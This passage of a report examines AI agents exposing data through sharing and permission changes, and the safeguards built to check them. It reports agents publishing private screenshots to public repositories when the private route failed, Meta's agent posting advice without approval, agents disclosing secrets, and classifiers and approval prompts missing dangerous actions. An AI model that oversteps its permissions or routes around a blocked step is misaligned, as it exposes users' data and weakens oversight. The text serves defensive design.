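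Some agents may still be unable to use the new option. It requires write access to the repository and a recent version of `gh`, and at launch it did not support GitHub Enterprise Server, which companies run on their own machines. It accepted the token from an ordinary `gh` login or a "classic" personal access token, so an agent with another kind of credential might have been unable to attach files privately. Releasebot's *Github CLI Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists a fix on 23 October that lets GitHub's server decide which automated apps' tokens may attach files.

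The new option also doesn't delete images that are already public or rewrite a skill that tells agents to create a public repository. Companies have to find and change those files themselves. One shared skill, *github-image-upload*, now tells agents to use `--attach` and to publish only if the task authorises it. If the installed version of `gh` lacks the option, the agent should finish preparing the images and report which version it needs, without upgrading the program on its own. Glow's agent had no comparable instruction to stop and report when it couldn't attach its screenshots.

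### What a search of public repositories can show

A search like Glow's can establish that certain images were public, what they showed and whose account held them, but not how often agents make this mistake, because nobody knows how many screenshots agents handled in total. If agents had produced 100,000 screenshots for private reviews, 13,000 public ones would be 13 per cent of the total, but if they had produced 10 million, it would be 0.13 per cent.

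The search also misses images that someone deleted before Glow looked or that agents uploaded to other websites, so the true number of leaked screenshots could be higher. Some methods may also leave images that are easier to find than others. For instance, Gitshot marks its images with a distinctive tag, so a search for that tag would make the tool's share look larger than it is.

A public image also doesn't prove that an agent chose to publish it. Some developers ran gitshot themselves, and others may have told an agent to use it. A commit that names an agent as co-author would suggest that the agent was involved, but it wouldn't show what the developer had asked for.

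The number of images is a poor measure of harm. One software vendor accounts for at least a thousand of them, roughly one in thirteen. A single screenshot of a client's withdrawal could do more harm than hundreds of screenshots of buttons. Finding an image in public also doesn't show that a competitor or criminal downloaded it. Glow has a commercial interest in drawing attention to the problem, because its business concerns AI on employees' computers, but the lab test supports its explanation and anyone can repeat it.

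### Cyera's review of public incident reports

A search of GitHub can find only what agents publish there. *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026) is a search of existing reports for many kinds of harm. Halamish and Tokarev, who work for the data-security company Cyera, collected 7,246 public records from September 2023 to May 2026. Their sources included the AI Incident Database, OECD trackers, security news and online discussions of system failures.

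The research team used a series of prompts to Claude Opus 4.7 to research the records, remove unsuitable ones and group the rest, then reviewed and adjusted the results by hand. This left 344 verified cases relevant to businesses, 188 of which involved no outside attacker.

Halamish and Tokarev don't report how often the model wrongly discarded a record. If even 1 per cent of the 6,902 records the process removed were genuine cases, the review would have missed 69, about three times the number in its category for exposed data.

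| Category | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Poor access control, bypassed safeguards and extra privileges | 59 |
| Data and secrets exposure | 22 |
| Real-world damage, such as deleted databases or lost money | 137 |
| Sum of the categories | 218 |

The category counts add up to 218, which matches neither 344 nor 188. The 188 incidents might produce 218 entries if some belonged to several categories, but Halamish and Tokarev don't say that they counted this way. They also give the number for data exposure as 18 in one passage, and describe the 188 both as cases without an attacker and as cases involving companies' production systems. The review is therefore better evidence that these failures happen than of how common each kind is.

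Few of the published examples involve a change to permissions. In one example, Claude Code displayed secret keys in a terminal despite explicit instructions not to. In another, a database that anyone could reach exposed an AI chatbot's customer records, possibly because a person had misconfigured it. The closest example to an agent changing cloud access is a user's report that Claude Code created a new Google Cloud project and billing setup without permission. Creating a project doesn't by itself show that anyone gained access to existing data.

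The review found only 27 cases between January and November 2025, then a sharp increase from December. Halamish and Tokarev connect the increase to the wider use of coding agents. Wider use would produce more incidents even if agents had not become less careful, and growing public interest would produce more reports. But a company has little reason to announce an exposure that it quietly fixed, so the 22 data cases are probably an undercount.

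### Meta's two-hour exposure

An agent can also contribute to an exposure without changing any permissions. In March 2026, some Meta employees gained access to sensitive company and user data that they were not authorised to see. The Information, which had seen an incident report and internal messages, reported that the incident began with an employee's question on an internal discussion forum. A software engineer asked an in-house AI agent to analyse the question, and the agent posted its advice on the forum without the engineer's approval.

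An AI agent at Meta gave wrong advice, and an employee followed it. The agent should have shown its reply only to the engineer who had asked for it, according to an account from The Verge quoted in Slashdot's *Rogue AI Triggers Serious Security Incident At Meta* (2026). The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* reports that the resulting extra access lasted for nearly two hours. Meta classed the incident as "SEV1", its second-highest level of severity.

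The agent gave inaccurate advice and showed it to more people than it should have. An employee took the technical action that exposed the data. Meta's spokesperson stressed this in a statement quoted in Landymore's *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta*, adding that further checks by the engineer would have prevented the incident. The post was labeled as AI-generated.

Meta has an interest in minimizing its agent's role, but its account fits the published reports. Several headlines used the phrase "rogue AI", which suggests that the agent opened the data itself. Human error isn't a full explanation either, because the employee would not have seen the bad advice if the agent had waited for approval.

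Engadget's *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission* reports that Meta's internal review found other problems that contributed to the incident, but does not specify them. A source said there was no evidence that anyone had used the access or made the data public, and Meta said that nobody had mishandled user data.

The public accounts don't identify the setting the employee changed or the systems the change opened. The setting could have been a role, a group or something that doesn't look like a permission, so nobody outside Meta can work out how much the change exposed or whether a preview would have shown it. A check on the agent's own permission tools would not have stopped the exposure, because the agent didn't use them.

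### Testing what agents disclose

Incident reports seldom show what an agent knew, but a test can control what information it receives. LeadDev's *Frontier AI models haemorrhage sensitive data* (2026) describes a study led by Wenjie Fu of Huazhong University of Science and Technology that tested whether agents could complete office tasks while keeping private information private. Frontier models broke the privacy rules at rates of up to 51 per cent.

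In one task, an agent had to negotiate a software renewal. It correctly told the vendor about current usage and competitors' prices, but it also disclosed the company's negotiating tactics, its contingency budget and a planned acquisition that would increase the number of users it needed. LeadDev reports that higher task completion rates often went with more privacy violations, so a ranking based only on finished tasks could favour the agents that reveal most.

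The study measured what agents disclosed in their work, not how far a permission change reached or whether an agent called a sharing tool correctly. The result is still relevant to sharing because these agents passed on sensitive information they could see. An agent given a full list of the files in a folder may therefore still share the wrong ones.

A test of sharing would have to compare access before and after the agent acts. Suppose an agent gets the task "Let Tom read the timetable". The timetable is in Anna's folder with home addresses and competitors' quotes, and Tom has no access at first.

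| What the agent does | Does Tom get the timetable? | Access beyond the task |
|---|---|---|
| Shares the timetable with Tom as a Viewer | Yes | None |
| Shares the whole folder with Tom as a Viewer | Yes | Tom can read the quotes and addresses |
| Opens the timetable to anyone with the link | Yes | Everyone else with the link can read it |
| Makes no change | No | None |

A test that checked only whether Tom could open the timetable would give the first three agents full marks. A better score has two parts. If *N* is the set of triples that the task requires and *R* is the reach of the agent's change, then

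excess access = *R* \ *N*

missing access = *N* \ *R*

Sharing the folder leaves no triples missing but creates two excess triples for reading. Doing nothing leaves one triple missing, so an agent can't get a perfect score by refusing every request. The score should also weight excess access more heavily when the files are sensitive.

If the user had asked the agent to share the whole folder, sharing it would match the request. Exposing the addresses would then be excessive only if the user didn't mean to share them, so the test's designers have to decide what the user meant before they score any agent.

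### Three failures with different causes

An agent can share too much because it doesn't know what a change exposes. It can also know and go ahead anyway, or choose a public route because the private one doesn't work. These failures can look identical in an access log, and the available cases provide stronger evidence for some than for others.

| Case | Failure it supports | Strength of the evidence |
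|---|---|---|
| Glow's lab test | Choosing a public route because the private one didn't work | Strong for this run, since the agent gave this reason |
| Screenshots that Glow found on GitHub | Probably the same | Moderate, because the agents' reasoning is mostly unavailable |
| Agents following the software vendor's skill | The same failure, repeated from saved instructions | Moderate, because an agent could follow the skill without hitting the obstacle itself |
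| Claude Code displaying secret keys | Perhaps disregarding a known restriction | Weak, because breaking an instruction doesn't show that the agent understood who would see the keys |
| The software-renewal test | Either disregarding the sensitivity of information or failing to recognise it | Weak, because the disclosure alone fits both explanations |
| Meta's internal exposure | None of the three | The agent gave bad advice, and an employee made the change |

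Glow's lab agent also came close to knowingly exposing confidential material, since it knew that the new repository was public. But its reasoning shows no sign that it recognised the screenshots as confidential and decided that this didn't matter. The evidence that an agent consciously accepted a harmful exposure is therefore weak in all of these cases.

None of them clearly shows an agent sharing a folder without knowing its contents, even though the sharing tools make this easy. The agent in *ClawsBench* that reported sharing an entire folder may have done this, but its report doesn't show whether it had looked inside. Such an exposure may also attract less attention than a public repository, because outside researchers can't run a search and find home addresses that an agent accidentally gave to Tom.

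A company could tell the three failures apart by giving an agent the same task under different conditions. In some runs, the sharing tool would report only that the call had succeeded. In others, the agent would see beforehand that sharing would give Tom access to the home addresses. If the agent shared the addresses only in the runs without this warning, it probably hadn't known that its action would expose them. If it shared them in both, it had either disregarded the warning or not understood why the addresses were sensitive.

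The company could test whether the agent creates public repositories because it lacks a private way to upload screenshots. It could repeat Glow's Minesweeper task with `gh` 2.98 and then with version 2.99 or later, using a credential that works with `--attach`. It would first have to remove any skill files about screenshots, because an agent could otherwise follow old instructions without looking for the new option. If the agent created public repositories only with the older version, the missing upload feature would be the likely cause. If it still created them with the newer version, giving agents a private way to upload would not be enough to prevent this.

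## Safeguards that check the reach of an agent's change

A safeguard outside the agent examines the agent's call and doesn't depend on its reasoning, so it can stop an excessive share whether the agent overlooked the extra files or knew about them. But it needs more information than the call contains.

### From request to decision

Sam asks an agent to "send Dana the launch plan". Dana works for an outside PR agency. The agent finds the plan in a Drive folder called "Spring launch" and tries to share the whole folder with her as a Viewer. The folder holds 40 files, none of which Dana can open yet.

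A complete safeguard would handle the call in five steps:

1. Intercept the call. A proxy, which is a program between the agent and Drive, holds the request before Drive receives it.
2. Compute the reach. Dana would gain read access to 40 files.
3. Attach sensitivity. Labels and earlier scans show that three files are Confidential: a supplier contract, a price list and the home addresses of product testers. The scanner couldn't read two videos, and it found nothing in the other 35 files.
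4. Compare the reach with the request. Sam asked for one file, so 39 of the 40 new triples are excess access.
5. Allow, narrow, ask or refuse.

| Result of the comparison | Decision |
|---|---|
| No excess access, and nothing sensitive in the requested files | Allow the call |
| Excess access, but a smaller change would meet the request | Narrow the call |
| An unclear request, or a requested file that is Confidential or unscanned | Ask the user |
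| Access that a company rule forbids | Refuse the call |

Sharing only the plan meets Sam's request, so the proxy narrows the call:

```
share(folder "Spring launch", Dana, Viewer)   40 new triples
share(file "Launch plan", Dana, Viewer)        1 new triple
```

The proxy should check the narrower call too. In SharePoint, for example, a reader can open a file's earlier versions by default, so sending Dana a PDF copy might be safer.

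The interception works only if the agent cannot bypass the proxy. An agent that holds Sam's Drive credentials could send the same request from a script. The proxy should therefore hold the credentials itself.

The comparison in step 4 is the hardest part to automate. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines an excessive action as one outside the minimal set that the user's request needs, but notes that this set is often unknown in advance. The proxy should work from Sam's own words, because an agent that has misread the request may say that Sam wanted to share the whole folder. If the folder contains two files called "Launch plan", the proxy should ask Sam which one to share.

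### Permissions on files instead of tools

Sharma and Grossman's AC4A checks whether an agent's permissions cover each call, and could catch the folder share. A function written for the application uses the call's arguments to work out which resources and actions it needs. In one test, a user let the agent read a calendar for June 2026, and AC4A blocked it from reading July and from adding an event on 29 June.

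Suppose Sam gives the agent permission to share only the launch plan. If the agent tried to share the folder, the function for Drive would translate that call into 40 files. After subtracting the plan, AC4A would find 39 files the agent has no permission to share, so it would block the call. A simpler system that only gave the agent permission to use the sharing tool would let it share either the plan or the whole folder.

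An AC4A permission specifies a resource and an action but no recipient, so sharing the plan with Dana and opening it to anyone with the link would need the same permission unless the application defined them as separate actions. A permission on a parent resource always covers its children, so a user couldn't let the agent share a folder but exclude the salaries inside it.

AC4A keeps permissions until someone removes them, so the agent could share the plan with another person next week. It also depends on the translation function, and enforces the wrong limit if that function leaves out some of the files that a call exposes. Sharma and Grossman consider writing and maintaining these functions the main practical difficulty. They tested AC4A on a game of tic-tac-toe and a flight booking, but report no rates of missed or wrongly blocked calls.

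### Labels on tools

Under mandatory access control, central rules apply regardless of what individual users or programs choose. Ji and colleagues' system, SEAgent, uses this approach for agents. It gives each tool fixed labels that describe the kind of object the tool acts on, the type and sensitivity of the action, and the trustworthiness and privacy of the results. SEAgent also records how information flows between users, agents, tools and databases. One of its rules blocks an agent from sending an email after a tool has returned highly sensitive personal data.

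In AgentDojo, a set of tests that use hostile text to try to hijack an agent, attacks succeeded 39 per cent of the time against an unprotected agent and never against SEAgent. SEAgent raised two false alarms on ordinary tasks, both after the agent looked something up on Wikipedia. In tests with several agents, SEAgent's rule checks averaged about 3 to 6 milliseconds.

These results may not carry over to Sam's request, which involves no attacker. Ji and colleagues assume that agents exceed their task only when hostile input prompts them to. SEAgent's labels also apply to the tool as a whole, so sharing one file and sharing a folder of 40 look equally risky if the agent uses the same tool for both. Its rules can match text in the call, such as the recipient's domain, but that text doesn't show what the folder contains. If no rule matches, SEAgent allows the call.

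When SEAgent asks the user about a call, the user can choose "Always allow this pattern", which creates a permanent exception for that flow of information. If Sam chose this while sharing a single file, the exception might also cover later folder shares.

### Scoring risk by its worst part

Shi, Du and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of research on agent security, score the risk of an action as

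risk = max(confidentiality, irreversibility, scope)

An action's risk depends on its confidentiality (how sensitive the data is), irreversibility (how hard it would be to restore the earlier state) and scope (how much of the system the action affects). The safeguard divides a trust score for the agent's information and tools by this risk. If the ratio is high, the action runs. If it is moderate, the safeguard asks the user, and if it is low, the safeguard blocks the action.

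This example uses invented scores on a scale from 0 to 1. Trust is 1, and the safeguard prompts the user when the ratio is below 1.5.

| Share | Confidentiality | Irreversibility | Scope | Maximum | Ratio | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A salary sheet with one colleague | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | Ask |
| Sixty internal drafts with 60 colleagues | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 | Run |
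| One internal draft with one colleague | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 2.0 | Run |

The maximum works well for the salary sheet. An average would let the share's low scope offset its high confidentiality, giving a risk of 0.43 and a ratio of 2.3, so the share would run.

The maximum fails for the 60 drafts. Moderately confidential content, a moderately large audience and copies that are moderately hard to recall add up to a serious exposure, but the score is the same as for one draft sent to one colleague. A formula that lets the risks accumulate would separate them:

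risk = 1 − (1 − confidentiality)(1 − irreversibility)(1 − scope)

This gives 0.94 for the salary sheet, 0.88 for the 60 drafts and 0.60 for the single draft, so the safeguard would ask about the first two and allow the third. But the formula is for combining independent probabilities, which these scores are not, so a company would have to test it on real shares before relying on it.

The maximum can also cause needless questions. Shi and colleagues give sending an email as an example of an action with the highest irreversibility. If a company scored outside shares the same way, all of them would get the maximum risk, including a shared canteen menu.

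### When a folder changes after approval

Sam approves sharing a different folder, "Press kit", with the PR agency's Google Group. At 10:00 the folder holds 12 files and the group has 5 members, which makes 60 person-file pairs. By 10:20, when the agent sends the request, a colleague has saved a supplier contract in the folder and the agency has added two people to the group. The share therefore creates 13 × 7 = 91 pairs, although the folder, group and role still match what Sam approved.

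Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, proposes checking an approval at the moment when the service applies the change, under the name commit-time authorization. For Sam's share, the conditions could be:

| Condition | What the service checks for "Press kit" |
|---|---|
| The approval is still in force | Sam hasn't withdrawn it |
| The facts behind it are current | The folder has the same 12 files and the group the same 5 members |
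| Earlier steps are complete | The sensitivity scan has finished |
| The request matches the approval | The folder, group and role are the same |
| The route is still valid | Nobody has cancelled the agent's task |

The facts have changed by 10:20, so the service refuses the share.

A single approval has to meet all the conditions. Suppose Sam's colleague Kim approved sharing the 13 files with the seven members but then withdrew that approval. A careless check might let the share through because Sam's approval is in force and the details in Kim's are up to date, even though nobody currently approves the share.

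Santos-Grueiro found 17 fixed security flaws of this kind in the agent products Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In 12, the product did something that the approval didn't cover. In the other five, an approval stayed valid after a relevant change, such as someone rewriting an approved script. Thirteen of the flaws were in OpenClaw, so the count doesn't show how common the problem is across products.

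Two frameworks for building agents, LangChain and OpenHands, run an approved call without checking whether the approval or the facts behind it have changed. OpenAI's Agents SDK ties its decision to a fingerprint of the call's arguments. This would detect a change of recipient, but probably not a new file in a shared folder, because the folder's identifier stays the same.

Santos-Grueiro also tested whether models would notice such changes themselves. The instructions allowed a change only while its approval and conditions still held, and one of these changed partway through the task. For each model, the table shows how many of 36 runs ended with an unauthorised change.

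| Model | No notice of the change | Notice of the change |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 |

Telling the agent about the change helped a great deal, but the service still needs its own check because an approval can also lapse after the agent last looks. In tests with LangChain, the ordinary version applied 28 changes without a valid approval, while the protected version refused all 28 in matching runs. Separate tests timed CommitGate, Santos-Grueiro's program for these checks, against a simpler program that enforced the same policy. CommitGate took less than a millisecond longer on average, in an operation of about 50 milliseconds. Because both programs enforced the policy, this difference isn't the full time that protection adds.

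The check can also refuse harmless changes. When 16 requests tried to change the same record at once, one succeeded and the other 15 failed because the information they relied on was now out of date. Attempts to share a busy folder could fail repeatedly for the same reason. The conditions should therefore include new files and changed labels, but not spelling corrections.

A company can't build this check into Google's or Microsoft's servers. Its proxy can recheck the folder and group just before sending the request, but that leaves a short gap before the change takes effect. In Santos-Grueiro's tests, such a recheck caught approvals that had already lapsed but missed those that lapsed afterward. The proxy could avoid most of the problem by sharing each of the 12 approved files directly with the five named people, so that a new file or group member would make no difference.

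If the proxy refuses a share, it should suggest an alternative that it would allow. In a coding test, three models lost permission to publish to a live system. In 11 of 12 runs, they published to an approved test area instead, as instructed. An agent without an approved alternative may look for its own, like the agents that posted private screenshots in public repositories.

### What an approval screen should show

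If the proxy had to ask Sam about the folder share, the screen could look like this:

```
Share "Spring launch" with Dana (outside the company)?

You asked for:    Launch plan
Dana could read:  40 files, including 3 marked Confidential
Not scanned:      2 videos
Later files:      Dana could also read anything added to the folder
Undo:             You can end her access, but not recall copies

[Share only Launch plan]   [See all 40 files]   [Cancel]
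```

The screen compares the request with its effect and offers the narrower action first. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, recommends making an action's consequences and reversibility clearer, and letting users distinguish between denying one action and ruling out a whole approach. Sam might want to refuse only this share, or to stop the agent from ever sharing folders outside the company.

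People set permissions more accurately when they can see the combined effect of the rules. In *User interface dependability through goal-error prevention*, Reeder and Maxion (2005) compared the Windows XP file-permission screen with Salmon, a design that displayed effective permissions. In an experiment with 24 people, participants using Salmon were up to four times as accurate on a representative task. Salmon also reduced goal errors, in which people set out to do the wrong thing, by 94 per cent.

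Those participants were trying to set permissions, whereas a person interrupted by an agent is usually trying to do something else and can get past the question with one click. User review contributed to 105 of 290 reports of problems in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*. Automatic approval played a part in 80 of them, and prompts that didn't explain the effect of a command in 31.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so this figure alone doesn't show carelessness. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 per cent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent when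 it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result, and the testers had less to lose than people working on their own projects. The decline during a session is still a good reason to ask rarely. Users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, so they seem to give some decisions more thought.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people who didn't work in software as they supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the user's request. Every prompt described the action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount involved.

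| How the agent got permission | Prompts per person | Excessive actions approved when prompted |
|---|---|---|
| The person decided on every action | 18.0 | 40% |
| A model allowed some actions and asked about the rest | 10.0 | 46% |
| The person wrote four rules in advance | 10.9 | 67% |

The model sent all seven excessive actions to the participants, who approved almost half of them. Writing rules in advance didn't help either, because people chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and so still had to decide case by case.

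Some of these approvals were reasonable. Among people who decided on every action, 88 per cent let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. Excluding that action, their approval rate falls from 40 to 32 per cent. But 35 per cent of the same group let the agent read private messages that the task didn't require.

### What agents block by default

In March 2026, Claude Code asked by default before every file change and shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that people stopped paying close attention to what they were approving. In auto mode, a classifier reviews the agent's actions instead. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August, unless the user or an administrator had chosen another mode. In October,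 Anthropic announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps on those plans. As of August, Enterprise customers still had to turn auto mode on themselves, so their administrators should check the current setting.

| Agent's action | Treatment in Claude Code's auto mode |
|---|---|
| Sending code or secrets to an outside destination | The classifier should never approve it. The user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally |
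| Uploading code or opening a pull request | The classifier checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted |
| Granting a cloud role | The classifier blocked a role that was much broader than the request |
| Sharing a folder or adding someone to a group | Anthropic's announcement describes no specific rule |

In the real case of the cloud role, an Anthropic employee had asked for read-only access to billing, and Claude chose a role with full control of the cloud account. The classifier compared the role with the request and noticed the mismatch. In another case, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, much like the agents with the screenshots. The classifier stopped that too.

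The classifier missed 11 per cent of the dangerous commands in the test with paid testers. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test of auto mode, cites an earlier Anthropic figure of 17 per cent missed on real traffic and found a much higher miss rate when the intended scope was ambiguous. Sam's request is ambiguous because "the launch plan" could mean a file or a folder of plans. Anthropic has strengthened the classifier since the 17 per cent figure, but still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

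According to Yan, OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, combines approval settings, fixed rules and a sandbox that limits what the agent can do on the user's computer. A sandbox can block the connection to Google Drive, but if it allows the connection, it doesn't limit how many files a share exposes, because the sharing happens on Google's servers. Santos-Grueiro found that Codex's documentation doesn't state what a one-time approval covers.

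### Fixed prohibitions and computed checks

A fixed prohibition, such as "never share outside the company", can be applied without any information about the folder. It runs quickly, takes little compute and is easy to explain. A computed check works out the reach of each change, so it can also catch excessive sharing between colleagues and allow harmless sharing with outsiders.

Suppose a company's agents make 1,000 permission changes in a month. Forty expose too much, 25 of them to colleagues and 15 to outsiders. Of the 960 harmless changes, 60 involve outsiders. Assume a computed check detects 90 per cent of the changes that expose too much and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the harmless ones.

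| Safeguard | Excessive changes that go ahead | Harmless changes interrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse every outside share | 25 | 60 |
| Compute the reach, then narrow or refuse | 4 | About 19 |
| Compute the reach, then ask a person | About 21 | About 19 |

The last row is based on the assumption that people approve 46 per cent of the excessive changes they see, as they did in Yan's study when a model selected the prompts. About 17 of the 36 excessive changes that the computed check detects would then go ahead anyway, so asking a person loses almost half of the check's benefit. The proxy should therefore narrow the call whenever it can, and ask a person only when the request is unclear.

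The computed check does worse if it can't list some folders or groups. If this happened with a tenth of the changes and the proxy asked about each one, it would interrupt about 113 harmless changes, more than the outright ban would. A company with many unreadable files or hidden groups would have to improve its listings first.

Fixed rules can also fail when the safeguard misidentifies which tools they cover. Yan built a classifier that sorted 120 tools by consequence, such as sending or deleting. With a rule to block one kind of action, it missed 14 per cent of the tools the rule should have covered and wrongly blocked 4 per cent of the others. Asking a person about uncertain cases reduced misses to 11 per cent but raised unnecessary interruptions to 7 per cent. A rule about "sharing" could also miss an agent that moves a confidential file into a folder outsiders can already read.

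The main argument against computing a change's full reach is the time and upkeep it requires. Checking a fixed rule takes milliseconds, whereas listing a drive of 100,000 files can take from half a minute to several hours, depending on the service's interface. The company can build the list in advance and update only the affected folder and group when an agent tries to share something. It also has to update the program when the vendor's rules change, as Google's did substantially for My Drive in 2025 and 2026.

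Fixed prohibitions make the most sense where nobody has a legitimate reason for an exception. For example, a company can keep Block Public Access on for an account that holds only payroll data and give its agents no permission to turn it off. If the computed check then missed a public grant, S3 would still block public access. Sam's agency does need some of the company's files, so a ban on outside sharing would prevent the company from sharing the launch plan as well as the contract, and the company needs the computed check for that folder.
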